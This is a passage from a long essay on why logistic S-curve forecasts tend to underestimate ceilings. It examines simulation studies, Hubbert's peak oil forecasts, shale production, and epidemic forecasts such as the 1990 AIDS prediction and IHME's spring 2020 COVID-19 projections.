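The errors in m and q offset each other, like the errors in the ceiling and the growth rate in Debecker and Modis's chart. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that the bias depended on the noise, the number of data points and how far adoption was from its ceiling. They attribute the bias to data too poor for the complexity of the model, a failure of practical identifiability.

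They also followed twelve real innovations, refitting the model as each new observation arrived. On average, when the observed number of adopters grew by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. At that rate, the forecast of saturation would be about 40% higher by the time the number of adopters had doubled.

The estimates drifted about as much in the simulations, where the model was true, as they did in the real data. Bias alone could therefore explain the drift in the real data, but Van den Bulte and Lilien don't rule out other causes. The population of potential buyers may have grown, prices and advertising may have changed, or buyers may have differed in ways the model ignores. When Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted a more flexible model that allows for such factors to data on six innovations, the estimates drifted more, because the same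 data had to determine more parameters.

The estimated ceiling can also drift downward as data are added. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) simulated data from the gamma/shifted Gompertz model, which includes the Bass model as a special case and allows buyers to differ in their readiness to buy. They then fitted the Bass model to increasingly long stretches of the data. The estimated ceiling rose as data were added, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found, when the simulated curves were more skewed to the left than a Bass curve, and fell when they were more skewed to the right. Twelve real adoption series showed both patterns.

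Skew doesn't always predict whether the estimated ceiling will rise or fall as data are added. A Gompertz curve is more skewed to the right than a logistic, yet logistic ceilings fitted to its early part are too low and would rise with more data. Bemmaor and Lee do show that the effect of choosing the wrong model can outweigh the downward bias from noisy data. When they fitted the correct model, the estimated ceiling again rose as data were added.

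Their forecasting results also show why success on simulated data is weak evidence that a method will forecast real data well. On simulated data, the more general model beat the Bass model at forecasting one, two and three periods ahead. On real data, it was better one period ahead, but its accuracy fell faster than the Bass model's as the forecasts extended further ahead.

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, sorted 29 published models into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. Using simulated data, they found it easier to identify the right class than the best model within it. They therefore recommend combining forecasts from several models, which tended to do better than the individual models. Averaging is less helpful for ceilings estimated from early data. For example, the logistic ceiling of 100 and the Gompertz ceiling of 8 billion, fitted to the same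 three points, have no useful average.

### Where the low bias comes from

Modis estimates that he fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to real data over 22 years. He says every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling. In his experience, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow, and noisier data increase this bias.

Forecasters who discard fits with no finite ceiling may add to the bias, and the three-point formula gives a rough idea of how much. The table is based on the early series from the earlier example of that formula, which has a true ceiling of 100, with independent random errors added to each level. It shows the median estimate when fits with no finite ceiling are counted as infinitely high, and when they are discarded.

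| Typical random error in each level | Fits with no finite ceiling | Median ceiling, all fits | Median ceiling, finite fits only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5% | 100 | 97 |
| 5% | 26% | 100 | 69 |
| 10% | 37% | 100 | 44 |

In this example, discarding fits causes all of the low bias in the median. With errors of 10%, the median estimated ceiling among the remaining fits is less than half the true ceiling.

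Discarding failed fits can't be the whole explanation in general. A nonlinear least-squares estimate can be biased even if every fit converges, and Van den Bulte and Lilien attribute their 20% to this kind of bias. The example has only three points, all from the first seventh of the curve, where failed fits are common. Fewer fits fail as the data approach the midpoint, so discarding matters less there. For very early data, discarding is probably a large part of the problem, and a forecaster could largely avoid that part by reporting how many fits had no finite ceiling.

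An experiment by Sandberg and colleagues illustrates that setting an upper limit on the ceiling has a similar effect. They took five points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, from 5 to 1 time units before the midpoint, with noise of 0.05. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, which starts with a probability for each possible value (the prior) and revises it using the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowing more about the underlying process improves estimates.

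The prior makes the second result look better than it is. It gave equal probability to every ceiling from 0 to 2, so its mean was 1, the true value, and a forecaster with no data would have estimated 1.00 every time. Based on Fisher information, the five points alone leave the ceiling with a standard error of about 2, twice its true value, even when the growth rate is known. The estimates varied by only 0.19 because the prior ruled out anything above 2.

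The average of 0.88 may also be partly due to the priors. The prior on the growth rate ran from 0 to 4, so its average was twice the true rate, and a higher growth rate goes with a lower ceiling. If the standard deviations describe the spread between repetitions, knowing the growth rate didn't reduce the typical error. Combining the average miss with the spread gives about 0.18 without that knowledge and 0.19 with it. This experiment therefore gives little support to the general advice to use outside knowledge, although the advice is sound.

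### Why the slowdown always seems near

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an outbreak person by person and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as it progressed. The true inflection point came at about day 20. Before then, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast, moving later as each day's data arrived. Anyone refitting the curve daily would have predicted on most days that the outbreak was about to slow, but this would have been correct only shortly before day 20.

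Noise in the last few observations partly explains this. If they are too low, growth seems to be slowing and the software puts the midpoint close to them. If they are too high, the software puts the midpoint far away or finds none, and the forecaster is less likely to believe the result. Sandberg and colleagues mapped the fitting error for every combination of ceiling and midpoint. With few data, a vast region of combinations fitted almost equally well. As data accumulated, the region narrowed to a long trench, and only later to a single clear minimum.

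Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. They suggest the same for the midpoint, although a lower bound there implies little more than that the slowdown may not have begun. If the damping grows in proportion to the level or faster, the early estimate is likely to be too low. If most of the damping arrives early and then increases slowly, they would treat the estimate as an upper bound instead. But the data needed to tell these cases apart usually come after the inflection point, so a forecaster has to choose between the bounds on other grounds.

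### Correcting the bias

Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually the one that gives the most weight to recent data. He adds that the forecaster must do this "within reason" and use judgment.

Giving more weight to recent points makes sense, because they contain most of the information about the ceiling. Keeping the highest result is harder to justify, because the amount it raises the estimate depends on which weights the forecaster tried, not on the size of the bias. With very early data, one of the fits may well have no finite ceiling, and the forecaster then has to rely on judgment to reject it.

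In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fits can underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30% of the curve. Wagenvoort corrects for this with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from an estimated curve, fits curves to them and measures how far the new estimates fall short. The method works because early data give nearly unbiased estimates of the growth rate and the noise, which the simulation depends on. It removes the average error, but Wagenvoort also found that the estimates vary widely, so a single corrected forecast can still be far off.

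### Modis's defense of the method

Modis shares the view that logistic growth under competition is a natural law, and he bases his case for the reliability of logistic forecasts on it. He argues that no niche in nature remains half filled under "natural circumstances". When marketers asked him what would happen to a forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he would ask how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. They always said many times, so he replied that the curve already allowed for it. In his view, only an event without precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, would be a valid reason to doubt the forecast.

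This reply is fair for shocks that recur throughout a product's history. It is weaker for early data, which don't cover the period when a market or population approaches its limit and so hold no precedent for what happens then, including an expansion of the limit itself. Modis also accepts a good fit as evidence of logistic growth only if the data cover a large section of the curve, which early data don't.

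Modis forecast the number of American Nobel laureates and tried to correct for the low bias, but ten years later the forecast was 18% too low. Two critics, Golden and Zantek, publicized the error. Modis replied that he had been unlucky and that 18% was within the expected error at 95% confidence, assuming an uncertainty of 10% on each data point. One error of that size is compatible with his tables, but it was in the direction of the bias he had tried to remove. It also covers only the first ten years, and the error in the ceiling will be larger if the true number continues to rise above the forecast.

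The 10% is also an assumption. Modis says that forecasters can usually make only a rough estimate of the uncertainty on each point, because the relevant error is the point's distance from the underlying logistic trend. When he returned to his data on American AIDS victims after ten years, he found revisions of up to 80% in some of the old numbers. A forecaster who underestimates such errors will take too small a margin from the tables.

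### The limits of simulated evidence

Simulated noise is usually independent from one point to the next, so it tends to average out. Disturbances in real growth often last for years, as the slump in American population growth did in the 1930s, and forecasters who fit a curve to the data can mistake such a slump for the approach of a ceiling. Simulations with independent noise therefore tend to underestimate the errors that forecasters make in practice.

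Simulations can also mislead when researchers treat patterns in the fitting errors as facts about the world. In their 2020 paper, Debecker and Modis note that simulated fits with lower growth rates had higher ceilings. They present the higher infection counts in countries with flatter COVID-19 curves as corroboration, and conclude that the way some countries slowed the virus probably increased the final number of infections. But the simulated pattern arises because the two estimates compensate for each other when fitted to the same data, so it gives no reason to expect that slowing a real epidemic would raise its total. Countries with large outbreaks may simply have taken longer to control them.

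The most serious limitation is that real growth may not follow the simulated formula. Wagenvoort compiled 120 histories of technologies and found that their growth was systematically asymmetric, so a margin of error calculated for the symmetric logistic doesn't strictly apply to these technologies.

Pearl and Reed's forecast of the American population was further off than Debecker and Modis's rule would suggest. The census counts they used reached 47% of their estimated ceiling of 197 million, and the errors in the counts were well below 10%, so the forecast came close to meeting the rule's conditions. For that ceiling, the rule gives a range of about 158 to 237 million. The American population passed 237 million in the 1980s and has since grown by more than 100 million.

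## The peak oil forecasts

Oil forecasters have an advantage over Pearl and Reed, who could not be sure that the American population had a fixed maximum. The oil in the ground is finite, and geologists can estimate how much is recoverable without a growth curve. M. King Hubbert relied on such an estimate for the field's best-known success, his forecast that American production would peak around 1970. Forecasters who tried to estimate the recoverable total from production data did much worse.

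### From the logistic curve to the bell curve

Let Q be cumulative production, meaning all the oil a region has produced so far. Hubbert's method assumes that Q follows a logistic curve. Its ceiling, K, is the ultimately recoverable resource, the total that will ever be worth extracting. Annual production is the slope of this curve:

dQ/dt = r·Q·(1 − Q/K)

Production is close to zero when extraction begins and again when Q approaches K. In between, it follows a symmetric bell curve that peaks at the inflection point of the cumulative curve, when half the recoverable oil has been extracted.

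In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) drew the curve of future American production by hand rather than with this equation. He required production to fall eventually to zero and the area under the curve to equal the recoverable total. He first applied the logistic function in 1959, to oil discoveries. According to UKERC (2009), a review of depletion models for the UK Energy Research Centre, he never explained in detail why he chose it.

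### The 1956 forecast for the United States

Hubbert, then a geologist at Shell, put the American total at 150 billion barrels without extrapolating the production curve. He started from 110 billion barrels on land, which the oil geologist Weeks had estimated by studying sedimentary basins. He raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, then added 20 billion for offshore oil, based mostly on government surveys. An independent estimate by another geologist, Pratt, came to about 144 billion barrels of crude.

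In case his estimate of 150 billion barrels was too low, Hubbert also drew a curve for 200 billion. The extra 50 billion equaled eight oil fields the size of the East Texas field, then the standard example of a giant discovery. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, describes the addition as arbitrary.

Once the total, K, is known, cumulative output, Q, and one year's output are enough to calculate the peak year. By the start of 1956 the United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels, including 2.42 billion in 1955, so annual output was 4.6% of cumulative output. On a logistic curve this percentage equals r·(1 − Q/K), which gives r, and the time left until the peak is ln(K/Q − 1)/r. The resulting dates are close to those Hubbert got by drawing.

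| Assumed total (billion barrels) | Share produced by 1956 | Peak by the logistic calculation | Peak on Hubbert's drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 35% | 1964 | about 1965 |
| 200 | 26% | 1972 | about 1970 |

American oil production peaked in 1970, matching Hubbert's curve for a total of 200 billion barrels. His curve for the total he had built up from geological estimates peaked five years too early. His forecast of the peak's height was less accurate. The Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* compares the forecast of 3 billion barrels a year with actual output of 3.5 billion in 1970. Hubbert also expected natural gas production to peak around 1970, at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year. It peaked in 1973, at more than 21 trillion.

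Other forecasters got similar peak dates from similar totals. UKERC recounts that Ayres predicted in 1953 that production would peak in 1960 if the total was 100 billion barrels and in 1970 if it was 200 billion. Analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a chart with a 1970 peak a month before Hubbert's talk. The success of Hubbert's 1956 forecast is therefore good evidence for the geologists' totals but only weak evidence for any particular curve.

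### What the production data could support

The geologists soon no longer agreed on how much oil the United States would ultimately produce. In a 1962 report, Hubbert reviewed 14 estimates made since 1956, which ranged from 145 to 600 billion barrels. He now fitted a logistic curve to production and chose an estimate of 170 billion.

Alfred Cavallo, a physicist and energy consultant, tested how strongly the data supported that choice. In *Hubbert's model* (*Oil & Gas Journal*, 2005), he refitted the curve to production from 1911 to 1961, fixing the total at various values from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The r² of the fit, which is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, was 0.9991 for a total of 150 billion and 0.9946 for the worst fit. The curve therefore fitted almost equally well for totals that differed by a factor of four, even with half a century of data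 ending nine years before the peak.

The best-fitting total, 150 billion barrels, implied a peak in 1964. Cavallo argues that Hubbert had good reason to reject it, because American wells were producing 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million. State regulators were holding output down to support prices. A total of 350 billion would have moved the peak to 1982, a date Hubbert excluded through his judgment about the total. His range of 170 to 225 billion put the peak between 1967 and 1973.

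Changing the type of curve had a similarly large effect. In 1962, Moore fitted a Gompertz curve to the same production data and got a total almost twice Hubbert's. *Methods of estimating ultimately recoverable resources* (Sorrell and Speirs, 2009) describes the two fits as comparable, although Wiorkowski judged Moore's to be poor.

The ceiling estimated from early data can also be far too high. UKERC cites Caithamer, who fitted a logistic curve to world oil production before 1970 without imposing an outside limit on the total. The fit gave a ceiling of 2.57 quadrillion barrels, roughly a thousand times what geologists think is recoverable.

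### Reading the total from a straight line

Hubbert later described a simple way to estimate the total from production data, which the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes popularized as Hubbert linearization. Dividing the growth equation by Q gives

(dQ/dt)/Q = r − (r/K)·Q

If production follows a logistic curve, plotting the ratio of annual to cumulative output against cumulative output, Q, gives a straight line. The line reaches zero where Q equals the eventual total, K, so forecasters estimate K by extending the line to the horizontal axis.

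Suppose a region has produced 20 billion barrels and is producing 1.6 billion a year, or 8% of the cumulative amount. When it has produced 40 billion, it is producing 2.4 billion a year, or 6%. The percentage has fallen by 2 percentage points over 20 billion barrels, so a straight line through the two values reaches zero at 100 billion. The line predicts 4%, or 2.4 billion barrels a year, when cumulative output reaches 60 billion. If the region is actually producing 3 billion a year then, the percentage is 5%, and a line through the last two values reaches zero at 160 billion.

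One reason the estimate tends to drift upward like this is that production often falls more slowly than it rose. On a Gompertz curve, which has this property, the plotted points follow a curve that flattens as Q grows, so a straight line drawn along the latest points reaches the axis below the true total. If the true total is 100, the estimate rises from 33 when cumulative production is 10 to 52 at 20 and 85 at 50, even with no noise in the data and no new discoveries.

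Another reason is that companies open up new areas or learn to drill deeper, which starts a new cycle of production. Each cycle bends the plot upward, and no one can predict this from the earlier points.

Forecasters who fit curves to discoveries instead of production face a further problem, because the first estimate of a new field's size is usually low. Hubbert calculated in 1967 that American fields would eventually yield 5.8 times their initial proved reserves, with half the increase coming in the first nine years. Unless forecasters correct for this growth, recent discoveries look smaller than they are, and discovery seems to be slowing when it may not be.

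Sorrell and Speirs tested linearization on ten oil-producing regions, which they left unnamed because the data were confidential. They counted a region as consistent if estimates from different stages of its history differed by less than 20% of the oil discovered there by 2007. Only four regions were consistent, three of the five that were past their production peak and one of the five that had not yet peaked. Ten regions are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is in the direction the mathematics predicts.

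In the worst case, Region B, the plot had three straight stretches. A forecaster using the earliest would have estimated total production at 14% of what the region had produced by 2007. The next stretch gave 67% and the latest 559%. Separating onshore from offshore production did not help, because both plots had similar breaks.

The American estimate was still unreliable after production had peaked. Sorrell and Speirs fitted a logistic curve to data up to 2007 and estimated a total of 257 billion barrels of crude oil and natural gas liquids, of which 227 billion had already been produced. Between 2008 and 2024, the United States produced more than 50 billion barrels of crude alone, exceeding the 30 billion barrels that the estimate had left for all future production.

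### How often production follows a bell curve

The largest test of the curve's shape is a 2007 study by Adam Brandt, which UKERC summarizes. Brandt fitted six simple models to 139 oil production histories, for regions ranging from American states to groups of countries. The models were a Gaussian curve (very similar to the logistic bell), a pair of straight lines and a pair of exponentials, each in a symmetric and an asymmetric version.

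Only 16 of the histories clearly failed to fit any of the six models. When Brandt allowed only symmetric models, the bell fitted best in 59 regions, or 42%, and the straight lines and exponentials in 26 each. When he also allowed asymmetric models, the asymmetric exponential fitted best most often, in 25 regions. Production usually rises and then falls, as Hubbert assumed, but a symmetric bell is only one of several shapes it takes.

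The asymmetry between the rise and fall of production matters most for estimates of the ceiling. Production rose faster than it fell in 67 of 74 regions past their peak. Weighted by output, the average rise was about 6% a year and the average decline about 2%. If production rose and fell exponentially at those rates, three-quarters of the oil would come after the peak, so doubling the cumulative production at the peak would give only half the true total.

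Real peaks are more rounded than that, so the error is probably smaller. UKERC also cites a study by the consultancy PFC Energy of 18 countries past their peak. On average, these countries had produced 54% of their estimated totals when decline began. This seems to support Hubbert's halfway rule, but the estimated totals are more likely to rise than to fall, and each rise lowers the share produced at the peak.

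Hubbert's method is also unreliable for smaller regions. *How Hubbert method fails to predict oil production in the Permian Basin* (Nehring, 2006) reports part of a hindcast on two long-established American oil regions, the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico and California's San Joaquin Valley. The method underestimated future production and total recoverable oil in both regions.

### The world forecasts

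In 1956 Hubbert also forecast that world production would peak around 2000, based on an eventual total of 1,250 billion barrels. He assumed that output at the peak would be about two and a half times the 1956 level. By 2000 it was more than four times the 1956 level and still rising.

The International Association for Energy Economics (IAEE) published a list of later forecasts for conventional oil, broadly the oil that flows from ordinary wells. The table shows some of them alongside Hubbert's first forecast.

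| Forecaster and year | Assumed total (billion barrels) | Forecast peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubbert, 1956 | 1,250 | about 2000 |
| Hubbert, 1977 | 2,000 | 1995 |
| Petroconsultants, 1995 | 1,800 | 2005 |
| Edwards, 1997 | 2,836 | 2020 |
| Campbell, 1999 | 2,000 | around 2010 |
| Bartlett, 2000 | 2,000 or 3,000 | 2004 or 2019 |

Between 1956 and 1977 Hubbert raised his estimate of total recoverable oil by 60% but moved his forecast of the peak five years earlier, to 1995, because production had grown much faster than he had assumed. The price shocks of the 1970s slowed the growth of demand, and production had not peaked by 1995.

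Two later forecasts became especially well known. *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), by the petroleum geologist Colin Campbell and his colleague Jean Laherrère, predicted that conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010. Deffeyes extended linearization to world production and, in *Beyond Oil* (2005), put the peak in late 2005.

World output of crude oil, including the light liquids that condense from gas wells, rose from about 74 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 82 million in 2024, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration. Sandberg and colleagues plot many forecasts of the world peak by the year each was made and the peak year it predicted. They conclude that such forecasts have failed fairly consistently, although data are plentiful and the assumption of a finite total is reasonable. Not all of the forecasts came from fitting a sigmoid, so the chart reflects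 the wider peak oil debate and is only a rough test of the curve.

The estimated totals kept rising. UKERC notes that Campbell's estimate rose from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. That is about 29 billion a year, at least as fast as the world was using oil, so his estimate of the oil still to be produced did not fall.

Here too, the date of the peak is less uncertain than the ceiling. Sorrell and Speirs calculate that in a simple logistic model of world production, another billion barrels delays the peak by only 4.7 days, so another trillion delays it by about 13 years. They found published estimates of total recoverable oil ranging from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels, and cite a study that put the peak between 2009 and 2031 using a range of totals and growth rates. The failed forecasts therefore show that forecasters were too confident about when the peak would come,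 not that it is far away.

### Was shale a different resource or a higher ceiling?

American production fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to 5.0 million in 2008. It then rose faster than ever before, passed the 1970 level in 2018 and reached 13.2 million in 2024, according to the Energy Information Administration's annual figures. A logistic curve with a total of 200 billion barrels and a peak of 3 billion a year in 1970 gives about 1.2 million barrels a day for 2024.

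The growth came mainly from shale and similar rocks, which are so dense that oil barely flows through them. Companies learned to drill horizontally along these rocks and fracture them with high-pressure fluid. (This oil is distinct from "oil shale", a rock that producers must heat to obtain oil, which Hubbert counted separately.)

Defenders of peak oil reply that the forecasts were about conventional oil, and that conventional oil did level off. The second point is well supported. In the International Energy Agency's figures, conventional crude production reached a plateau of around 70 million barrels a day in the second half of the 2000s, close to the dates given by Campbell, Laherrère and Deffeyes. Hubbert, too, limited his 1956 total to oil that was "producible by methods now in use". On this view, shale is a second resource with its own curve, and its output should not be added to the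 old total.

This defense holds for some of the forecasts of conventional production, but it does not justify using the method to forecast how much oil a country or the world will produce. Sorrell and Speirs report that by 2007, before shale mattered much, the United States had produced 21% more crude than Hubbert's last estimate of the total it would ever produce. Some of the excess came from the deep water of the Gulf of Mexico, which he could not have anticipated from the logistic curve. Nehring's two basins had also exceeded their forecasts by 2006.

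What counts as conventional oil is also partly a matter of choice. Sorrell and Speirs attribute some of the lowest estimates of the world total to an excessively narrow definition. If a forecaster can reclassify any unexpected oil as a different resource, no amount of production can contradict the forecast. A plateau does not prove that conventional oil was running out either, because prices, producers' quotas and competition from shale all affect how much of it companies choose to extract.

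The ceiling moved because the amount of recoverable oil depends on prices and technology as well as on geology. The economists Morris Adelman and Michael Lynch argued in 1997 that treating this amount as fixed was the basic mistake. The oil in shale had always been there, but high prices and better drilling made it worth extracting, much as new land and machines raised the number of people a territory could support. Oil still has a physical limit, but the fitted curves were not estimates of it.

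Forecasters can add a separate logistic curve for each new resource, but, as with Pearl and Reed's successive stages, they need to know how many more are coming. Hubbert faced this question in 1956 with Illinois, where production had peaked once after geologists searched for oil by studying surface rocks and again, much higher, after they began using seismographs. He expected a third cycle about as large as the first two combined, because known fields would yield more oil if producers flooded them with water, and nobody had yet explored the deeper rocks.

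## Epidemic forecasts made before the peak

The running total of cases in an epidemic usually follows an S-curve. Its inflection point is the day with the most new cases, so forecasting the peak of an epidemic means forecasting that point.

Growth can slow because fewer people are left to infect. If each case would cause three more in a population with no immunity, new infections start to fall once only a third of people are still susceptible. This slowing increases with the number of past cases, much as the logistic equation assumes, and the size of the population limits the ceiling. Growth can also slow because people stay at home or governments close schools and businesses, and it can then stop after only a small part of the population has caught the disease. In that case the ceiling depends on how much people change their behavior and for how long, which early case counts cannot show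 because those decisions have not yet been made.

### A bend that is not a ceiling

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the second kind of slowing. The standard epidemic model divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. Castro and colleagues added a group of confined people, who are susceptible but can't catch the disease while they stay at home:

dS/dt = −β·S·I/N − q·S + p·C

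dC/dt = q·S − p·C

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − λ·I

S, C and I are the numbers of susceptible, confined and infected people, and N is the population. β is the transmission rate, and λ is the rate at which infected people recover or die. People enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, which covers both essential workers and people who ignore the rules.

While few people are infected, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − λ. Once confinement starts, the share of people still mixing falls toward p/(p + q), and the growth rate falls toward β·p/(p + q) − λ. If this new rate is negative, cases peak and decline. If it is positive, cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until few susceptible people are left. Growth slows either way, so a slowdown doesn't show that saturation is near.

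Castro and colleagues' central estimates for Spain show how large a misleading bend in the curve can be. Their daily rates are 0.425 for β, 0.021 for λ, 0.062 for q and 0.007 for p. With these values, active cases double every 1.7 days before confinement. Confinement eventually leaves about 10% of people mixing and cuts the growth rate by 95%, yet cases still double every 31 days. If p is 0.002 instead, about 3% of people go on mixing and cases peak two months after confinement begins. Eighteen days into confinement, the two epidemics are hard to tell apart because their active cases differ by about 7% and are growing by roughly 13% a day in the first and 12% in the second.

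A logistic curve can't describe an epidemic that slows without stopping, because logistic damping always brings growth to zero. Castro and colleagues make this objection to logistic and Gompertz fits in general. Such a fit gives a ceiling even when the epidemic isn't approaching one.

### Spain in March 2020

Spain closed its schools on March 11, 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown on March 14. Castro and colleagues fitted their model to the official counts up to March 29. Their Bayesian fit gave a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the epidemic. The model matched the past data well, but its 95% range of forecasts extended from cases leveling off to continued exponential growth.

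On March 30 the government also closed all businesses that did not provide key services, and active cases peaked around April 18. The 26% estimate assumed that the earlier measures would continue unchanged, so this peak doesn't show that the estimate was too low. Castro and colleagues think the stricter measures may have played an important role, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

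Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues generated a complete, noise-free series from their own equations, using parameter values for which confinement only slows the epidemic. When they fitted the model to the growth phase, the forecasts still varied widely and included a 3% chance that confinement would bring the epidemic under control. Part of this spread probably arose because the fit did not assume the data were perfect and had to estimate the amount of noise, as forecasters must with real data.

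The end of the epidemic remained uncertain even after the peak. Forecasts from data up to April 18 or May 9 became inaccurate after about two weeks. Forecasts of when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 active cases spanned about three months, centered on the end of October.

### The AIDS forecast of 1990

In March 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California forecast that new AIDS cases in the United States would soon decline. They used Farr's law, a rule from 1840 that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically along a bell curve. The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives their numbers. Annual cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, the last year of data. Bregman and Langmuir expected a peak of 21,978 in 1988, then a fall to 921 in 1995, bringing the total to 200,000.

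When annual cases follow a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's is multiplied by the same factor each year. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives the factor in this forecast as 0.8647. The forecast for 1988 was 1.137 times the count for 1987. The ratio for 1989 would therefore be 1.137 × 0.8647 = 0.983, a fall of 1.7% from 1988, and the percentage fall would increase each year after that.

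A small error in this factor changes the forecast greatly. If it had been 0.95, with the same starting point in 1987, the peak would have come in 1992 and the forecast for 1995 would have been about 27,000 cases, 30 times as many.

AIDS cases passed the forecast total within two years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 206,392 by the end of 1991, according to its report *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. The count reached 501,310 in October 1995, according to the CDC's *First 500,000 AIDS Cases* (1995). CancerNetwork's *CDC Reports Most Recent AIDS Figures* (1996) gives an estimate of 62,600 new cases in 1995, 68 times the forecast for that year.

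Some of the excess arose because the CDC widened its definition of AIDS in late 1987 and again in 1993. But the total had passed 200,000 before the second change, and the first can hardly explain a gap this large.

Evidence available at the time contradicted the forecast ceiling. AIDS develops years after HIV infection, so the case counts reflected much earlier infections. Nishiura notes that critics cited a late-1980s survey estimate of the number of infected people, which was about five times the total number of AIDS cases that Bregman and Langmuir expected. Most people who would later develop AIDS were therefore already infected, but the curve could not account for them. The journal published two critical editorials alongside the forecast.

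The alternative to fitting a curve was to estimate how many people had HIV and how long they would take to become ill. This method also produced large errors. *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold* reports that the CDC's first projections of this kind were too high, then fell over four rounds to match the reported numbers as estimates of infections and incubation times improved. Those estimates came from outside the case counts, so forecasters could improve them without waiting for the peak.

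### American COVID-19 deaths in spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published the best-known American forecasts of the pandemic's first months, and White House officials often cited them. Its first model fitted reported deaths with a curve that had the same three unknowns as a logistic. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that IHME distrusted standard epidemic models because their assumption that people mix at random implied millions of American deaths and ignored changes in behavior.

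The table compares IHME's forecasts with the 156,668 deaths Johns Hopkins University had counted by August 4, as reported in Medical Xpress' *US adds 1,300 virus deaths in 24 hours* (2020). The first forecast ran to late July and the others to the beginning of August. The forecasts come from IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), its later announcements, and Reuters' *U.S. coronavirus deaths projected at over 74,000 by August* (2020).

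| Date of forecast | Forecast deaths | Percentage of the count on August 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 26 | about 81,000 | 52% |
| April 13 | 68,841 | 44% |
| April 17 | 60,308 | 38% |
| April 27 | 74,073 | 47% |
| May 4 | 134,475 | 86% |

The forecast got worse as the peak approached. On April 17, IHME (2020) announced that daily deaths might have peaked two days earlier and gave its lowest forecast of total deaths, with a range of 34,063 to 140,381. The actual total was above that range but just inside the wider one forecast in March, 38,000 to 162,000.

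By mid-April the data seemed to have reached the inflection point, where a symmetric curve should give a fairly good estimate of the saturation level. But the second half of the epidemic did not mirror the first. GeekWire reported that when IHME raised its forecast later that month, it cited flatter peaks than expected in many states and a slow fall in deaths afterwards. Oil production usually shows the same asymmetry.

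Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) had warned of this on April 14 in *Caution Warranted*. They compared the method to Farr's law and cited Bregman and Langmuir. They also pointed out that the model's shape was based on the few places already past their peaks, mainly Hubei province in China. China had imposed stricter controls than other countries did, after only 17 deaths, so its rapid decline was a poor guide to the American one. They thought the model might be reliable only in the short term.

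On May 4, IHME (2020) combined the curve with a transmission model that could account for increased mixing, and the forecast nearly doubled. Most of the change came from a new assumption about the period after the peak, when many states were easing their restrictions.

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) tested IHME's daily forecasts. They found that on each day from March 30 to April 2, the next day's deaths fell outside the 95% interval in 51% to 76% of states, when about 5% would be expected. Updates in April brought deaths in most states inside the intervals, but mainly by making the intervals much wider, and the central forecasts did not improve.

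Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, examined IHME and three other models for New York State. Only 10.2% of the daily death forecasts came within 10% of the count that each model was trained on. In late March IHME greatly overestimated the number of intensive care beds the state would need. From the third week of April it underestimated the number, and late that month it forecast that the state would need none by mid-May.

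These tests are a partly unfair measure of the curve. Delays and corrections made the daily counts erratic, and one version of the New York data had a negative number of deaths on April 19. An error in forecasting the next day's count is also little evidence of an error in the forecast ceiling. The evaluations do show that the stated uncertainty was much too small, and in the bed forecasts, the curve declined too fast after the peak.

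*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) defends IHME by arguing that its numbers were projections of what would happen if people continued to keep their distance, and that critics misread them as forecasts of what would actually happen. IHME stated that condition plainly in its March announcement, and many states eased their restrictions in May. The defense therefore explains part of the gap between 60,308 and 156,668, but not the flatter peaks and slow declines that IHME had already reported in April. As with Pearl and Reed's forecast, users also needed to know how likely the condition was to hold.

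### A ceiling of 14 million cases worldwide

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Epidemic Trends in COVID-19 with Logistic Model and Machine Learning*, fitted a logistic curve to confirmed cases up to June 16, 2020, to estimate the ceiling for the whole world. They entered this estimate as an upper limit in Prophet, a time-series forecasting program, which projected the path to the limit but could not correct the limit itself. They forecast a total of 14.12 million cases and a peak in late October.

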